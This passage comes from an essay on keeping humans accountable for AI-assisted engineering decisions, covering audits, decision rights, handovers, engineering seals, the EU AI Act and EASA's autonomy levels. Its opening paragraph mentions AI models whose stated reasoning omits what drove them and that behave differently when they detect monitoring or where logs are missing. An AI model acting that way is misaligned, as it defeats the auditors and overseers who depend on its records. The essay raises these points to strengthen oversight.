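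A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice, so auditors should check it against what the model did and how its choice changes when they alter the inputs. Rao and colleagues also cite warnings that AI systems might behave differently when they detect monitoring. Auditing has some advantage over a laboratory test in this respect, because auditors examine real decisions and select them after the machine has made them. If the selection is random, the machine cannot predict which decisions will be audited. It could still behave worse where no records are kept, so auditors should also look into gaps in the logs.

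Finally, audits tend to shrink. After a year without a serious finding, a manager will see the auditors as an expense and propose a smaller sample. Arthurs accepts that reliable performance can justify less review, but wants the organisation to show the evidence for that decision. The organisation should also disclose what the smaller sample can no longer rule out. If it cuts the sample from 3,000 decisions to 300, a clean result rules out only error rates above 1%, instead of those above 0.1%. At 10,000 decisions a day, a 0.1% error rate means ten faulty decisions and a 1% rate means a hundred.

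## Who holds authority and who answers for the result

When an engineer designs a part by hand, the same person usually makes the choice, controls it and answers for it. AI can divide these responsibilities among several people. For example, a manager who cuts an audit sample accepts a greater risk of undetected faults on the firm's behalf, but if one of those faults breaks a bracket, investigators will probably start with the engineer whose name is on the drawing.

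Authority here means the right to make a decision. Control means the practical ability to change what happens, which Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Accountability is the duty to answer for a decision, and liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The table compares an engineer who designs one bracket with the engineer who approved forty AI-generated designs in an afternoon.

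| | Designing one bracket | Approving forty |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The engineer | The engineer |
| Control | The engineer | Mostly the people who configured the software and set the engineer's workload |
| Accountability | The engineer, who can explain the choice | The engineer, who doesn't know why the software discarded the other shapes |
| Liability | Usually the firm | Usually the firm, and perhaps the software's supplier, depending on the contract and the law |

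The second engineer signs for choices they had no real chance to examine. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm buys the software, leaves its approval form unchanged and never asks whether the person signing still has control.

### Designing the organisation before the model's controls

Jimmie McEver, a scientist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues in INCOSE's June 2026 issue that organisations tend to start with the wrong part of the problem when they test an AI model for bias, document its abilities and require a human in the loop. These steps don't settle who may act on the model's output or what should happen when conditions change. McEver would settle those questions first, using a framework from the military theory of command and control. Its three parts are who holds which decision rights, how the people and machines interact, and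 what information each has.

McEver describes an organisation that uses AI to rank inspections and repairs across a fleet of vehicles. Suppose the vehicles are trucks at several depots. The AI recommends an order for the repairs, but a fleet manager has the right to override it, for instance because a truck has to make a delivery first. The system logs each override because a pattern of overrides may show where the model's assumptions are failing, McEver explains, and the logging implies no distrust of the manager. If managers at one depot keep moving brake repairs up the list, the model may have been trained on data from trucks on flat roads, while theirs drive in the mountains.

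The manager only monitors the AI's recommendations while the model's confidence is high, but has to actively approve them when it falls below a threshold. The manager therefore moves from being "on the loop" to "in the loop" when the AI's advice has the weakest support.

Technicians see each recommendation and the main factors behind it. A technician who knows that a part has been running hot can then point out that the model has no data on it.

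McEver also treats trust in an AI as a decision about authority. A hospital decides which operations a fully trained surgeon may perform alone, which need a second opinion and what triggers a review. An organisation still has to make such decisions after a surgeon passes an exam or an AI passes a technical test, and it can limit what it permits and withdraw permission later.

### Rehearsing the handover

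The switch from monitoring to approval is the most demanding part of the scheme, because the manager has to take a larger role just as the situation becomes harder to understand. McEver compares an organisation that has never practised the switch to a military unit that gains false confidence from rehearsals that leave out the hard parts.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a handover from automation to people can go. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems, describes how ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left two relatively junior pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The pilots needed to lower the nose to recover, but it was soon so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning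 stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

In theory, the pilots had the authority, time and information to save the aircraft. But both had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Elish reports that loss of manual skill may have been a main reason they failed to recover.

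A fleet manager has hours instead of minutes to respond, but can also be out of practice. A firm could rehearse on an ordinary morning, with the trucks parked, by setting the model's displayed confidence artificially low and watching what the manager does. The exercise might show that the manager doesn't notice the change or doesn't know which records to check. It might also show that nobody on the night shift has the authority to approve anything.

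### What the fleet scheme depends on

The scheme needs a confidence score that tracks how often the model is right. McEver concedes that AI can be "confidently wrong", which weakens the trigger. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations a day, 80 with a stated confidence of 95% and 20 with 60%, and the manager has to approve only the 20. If the scores are accurate, about 12 recommendations are wrong, and the manager sees eight of them. If the AI is right only 75% of the time when it states 95%, about 28 are wrong, but the manager still sees only eight of them and the same scores on the screen.

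The firm should therefore check the scores against results, as O'Leary and Ledford do with their data-matching software. It can also add triggers that don't rely on the model's confidence, such as a type of truck missing from the training data, a recommendation that conflicts with the manufacturer's service schedule, or a sudden rise in overrides at one depot.

The log of overrides is useful only if someone can interpret it. Analysts learn nothing about the model when a manager overrides it because a truck has a delivery on Saturday. A fall in overrides could mean that the model has improved or that managers have stopped checking it. Letting managers choose a reason from a short list would give analysts most of what they need without discouraging overrides, as requiring a written explanation would.

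Low confidence may also affect many trucks at once. A sudden cold spell could push 60 recommendations below the threshold on the same morning, leaving a manager who usually approves 20 with the kind of backlog that makes reviews shallower.

Technicians need some authority too. If a technician reports a hot part but nobody reads the report until Monday, the truck leaves anyway. The firm could let any technician hold a truck for an hour while someone checks it, which would make technicians' reports much more useful.

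McEver's article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the framework. The framework doesn't supply the threshold or the number of managers, but it is still a good way to find gaps. A firm using it may find that it can't name the person who approves repairs at night, a problem that no test of the model would reveal.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

Licensing rules in the United States are already meant to keep authority and control together. An engineer who seals a document, certifying it under their licence, must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a training presentation from North Carolina's transport department, summarises the state's rule. The engineer must directly control and supervise the work, have full professional knowledge of it, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They must also have the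 authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress as well as at the end.

Using AI doesn't relax these duties. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors holds engineers fully responsible however much they use AI. They must also keep their calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs to show that they were in charge.

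The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applies the same idea in its ethics opinions, which guide engineers but are not law. NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) lists five new cases, one of which, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, is about AI. In it, an environmental engineer whose mentor has retired uses AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the designs only a cursory review. The client then finds that the designs have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

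NSPE's ethics board accepted an engineer's use of AI to draft a report because the engineer had checked it thoroughly. It objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board decided that using AI for the designs was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. It compared using AI properly to directing an intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations, and accepts a result only after understanding it.

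The board has taken a similar view of earlier technology. In 1990 it let engineers seal drawings made with computer-aided design software if they had prepared the drawings themselves or directed the engineers who did. In 1998 it considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting someone who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. The board ruled that an engineer with no relevant experience could not ethically offer design services based on the CD-ROM.

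NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires an engineer to take part "from conception to completion" and excludes one who only reviews documents that others have prepared. The engineer with forty pages would not meet this definition even with a week to read them, unless they had also helped to set the loads, priorities and limits that the software used.

The definition also requires that engineering decisions come from the engineer personally or from "others" under the engineer's direction. It is unclear whether an AI can be one of these others. The comparison with an intern suggests it can, but the board also holds that AI cannot replicate mentorship and critical discussion. The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. In the discussion, the board finds that the AI contributed enough to warrant telling the client, but it concludes that the engineer has no duty to do so unless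 the contract requires it.

These rules matter most for work such as bridges and water systems. Many US engineers who design manufactured products don't need a licence, so the design for a bracket may never carry an engineer's seal. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) addresses the profession more broadly and also leaves engineers responsible for the final decision.

### The EU's duties on oversight and records

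The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations and distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. The main oversight and record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

Article 12 requires providers to build automatic logging into these systems, according to the summary in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12*. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely.

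The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include managing critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities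 must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amended Act could cover the surgical tracker if the tracker used a trained model to detect tags. The Act counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. If the tracker is also a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale, its manufacturer will have to provide logging and a way to override it, and the hospital will have to appoint competent people to oversee it. The Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The hospital would need to keep them for longer than that, because a patient may discover a forgotten clamp years later.

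Software used in an office to design brackets would probably fall outside these duties, because that use is not listed and the software is not part of the finished product. The amendments also moved machinery into a group of products to which Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not apply directly. The European Commission can write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules instead.

Even where the Act applies, it does not require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that its awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A warning in the manual could make the engineer aware of automation bias, but they would still have only six minutes for each page.

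*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, warns that companies often rely on an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervention, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. McEver's scheme would produce most of this evidence.

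### Aviation's levels

The AI Act covers aviation only indirectly, through the sector's own safety rules. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing those rules around levels of AI. Older automation scales measure how much the machine does, while EASA's levels also depend on who remains accountable. The table combines the levels in EASA's 2024 concept paper with those in a paper EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in September.

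| Level | What the AI does | Who answers for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information that feeds into no decision | As now |
| 1 | Helps a person who decides and acts | As now |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out some actions while a person oversees them and can override | The person who oversees the AI |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person monitors remotely | Not settled |
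| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved in the operation | Not settled |

At Level 2, the pilot and the AI might share a descent. The AI controls the aircraft's speed, while the pilot controls its attitude (the angle at which it flies) and does not touch the throttles. EASA's principle is that either may be in charge of a task, but never both at once. This should make it clear who is doing what, which the pilots of Flight 447 did not know when they moved their controls in opposite directions.

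At Level 2, the pilot is still accountable for actions the AI chose. That is reasonable only if the pilot can really oversee them, and EASA acknowledges that simply placing a person in the loop "is not enough". It advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For advanced automation, it also tells them to ask who remains responsible, a question EASA has not yet settled in its own guidance.

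Most of this framework is still a proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposed specifications, from November 2025, help prepare for Levels 1 and 2. It adds that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation. The draft guidance EASA (2026) released in June adds Level 3, with comments due by 12 August. In its 2024 paper, EASA planned to initially exclude machine learning from components that need the two highest levels of development assurance, so a high level of autonomy on this scale does not mean that EASA would approve it for the most critical functions.

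For design work, EASA's position on tools is more useful than the levels. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on the output for safety should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore test each AI-designed bracket independently or gather strong evidence that the software works. The engineer's six-minute review should not count as independent verification, even if the form records it as such.

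### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish shows how a signature, which is supposed to guarantee that someone will answer for a failure, can direct blame at the wrong person. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of a technology that the operator barely controlled. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

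After Flight 447 crashed, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be at fault under these rules.

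At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water began draining away. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying more water, because their instruments suggested that there was too much. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room did not display the water level directly and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter.

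Self-driving cars can create the same problem. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the system was driving. But the local police chief suggested soon afterwards that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

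The person closest to a failure does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technician. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. This suggests that engineering firms could, as a precaution, avoid naming a culprit until someone has examined the software, the workload and earlier management decisions.

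Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The study concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Some of the operators also made serious mistakes. Still, the cases refute the claim that a human signature is enough to ensure accountability. The engineer with forty pages can lose a job or a licence without being able to explain the software's choice or correct the setting that caused it.

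An engineer's signature means more when the engineer can refuse to sign. Someone whose licence is at stake has a good reason to tell a manager that forty reviews can't be done in one afternoon, and the rules on responsible charge support that refusal. The rules give less support if the manager can ask someone else to sign.

### Moving responsibility upstream

Responsibility can also rest with those who design, approve and fund the arrangement. The SEC brought its case over Knight Capital's runaway trades against the firm, whose procedures had failed, rather than the technician who missed the eighth server. NSPE's position statement on AI (2023) calls for people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet professional licensing standards. NSPE's *AI Advances* adds that a qualified person should have the authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods.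 *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering firms, urges firms to manage their organisation's capabilities as well as the technology.

If a bracket from the afternoon of forty approvals cracks, the firm might divide the responsibility like this:

| If the cause was... | The person who should answer is... |
|---|---|
| a badly chosen price per gram | the engineer who set it |
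| the use of the software on parts it was never tested for | the chief engineer who allowed that use |
| a review too short to find the fault | the manager who set the workload |
| a known fault that nobody had the money to correct | the executive who refused the budget |
| a fault that the reviewer saw and ignored | the reviewer |

The risk is that everyone in the table blames someone else. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 accidents to show how the involvement of many programmers and executives can hide the responsibility of key individuals. A firm can reduce this risk by naming the responsible people in writing before anything fails and getting each of them to accept the role. It also has to give them the power that goes with the role, or the chief engineer becomes another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The firm itself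 should remain able to pay compensation, because the people named may be unable to cover an injured person's losses.

Annett and Giordano (2026) make a related argument about military AI in *Losing the Loop*. Both work at the US National Defense University but write in their own names. They argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply when a machine becomes more autonomous. People can engage by checking the AI's output when its autonomy is low, but at high levels they engage mainly by designing the system, authorising its use and setting its limits. In their view, the most dangerous conditions are passive oversight and responsibility spread so widely that nobody clearly holds it.

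This explains why a car's emergency brake can be highly autonomous and still safe. The driver has no part in the decision to brake, but engineers have worked on the brake's settings and tested it thoroughly. It also explains why the forty approvals were risky even though nothing could happen without a person's approval.

But greater autonomy can itself weaken engagement because, as Bainbridge observed, people who rarely have to intervene lose the skill to do so. Autonomy can also make any lapse more harmful, because a machine that acts without waiting makes more faulty decisions before anyone stops it. More engagement does not always help. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was the better judge.

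Annett and Giordano offer reasoning but no measurements. Their definition of involvement is broad enough to include "upstream design authority", so after almost any accident someone could claim that people had not been involved enough. The argument becomes testable if an organisation decides in advance what involvement should look like. Annett and Giordano propose transparent outputs, auditable decision logs and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates.

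An engineering firm could also record when people upstream last changed a rule, refused a release or withdrew a permission, and why. If the chief engineer has done none of these things in two years, the software may have worked well, or the chief engineer may have stopped checking it. The firm could find out by asking the chief engineer to explain the current settings and comparing the answer with a fresh audit.
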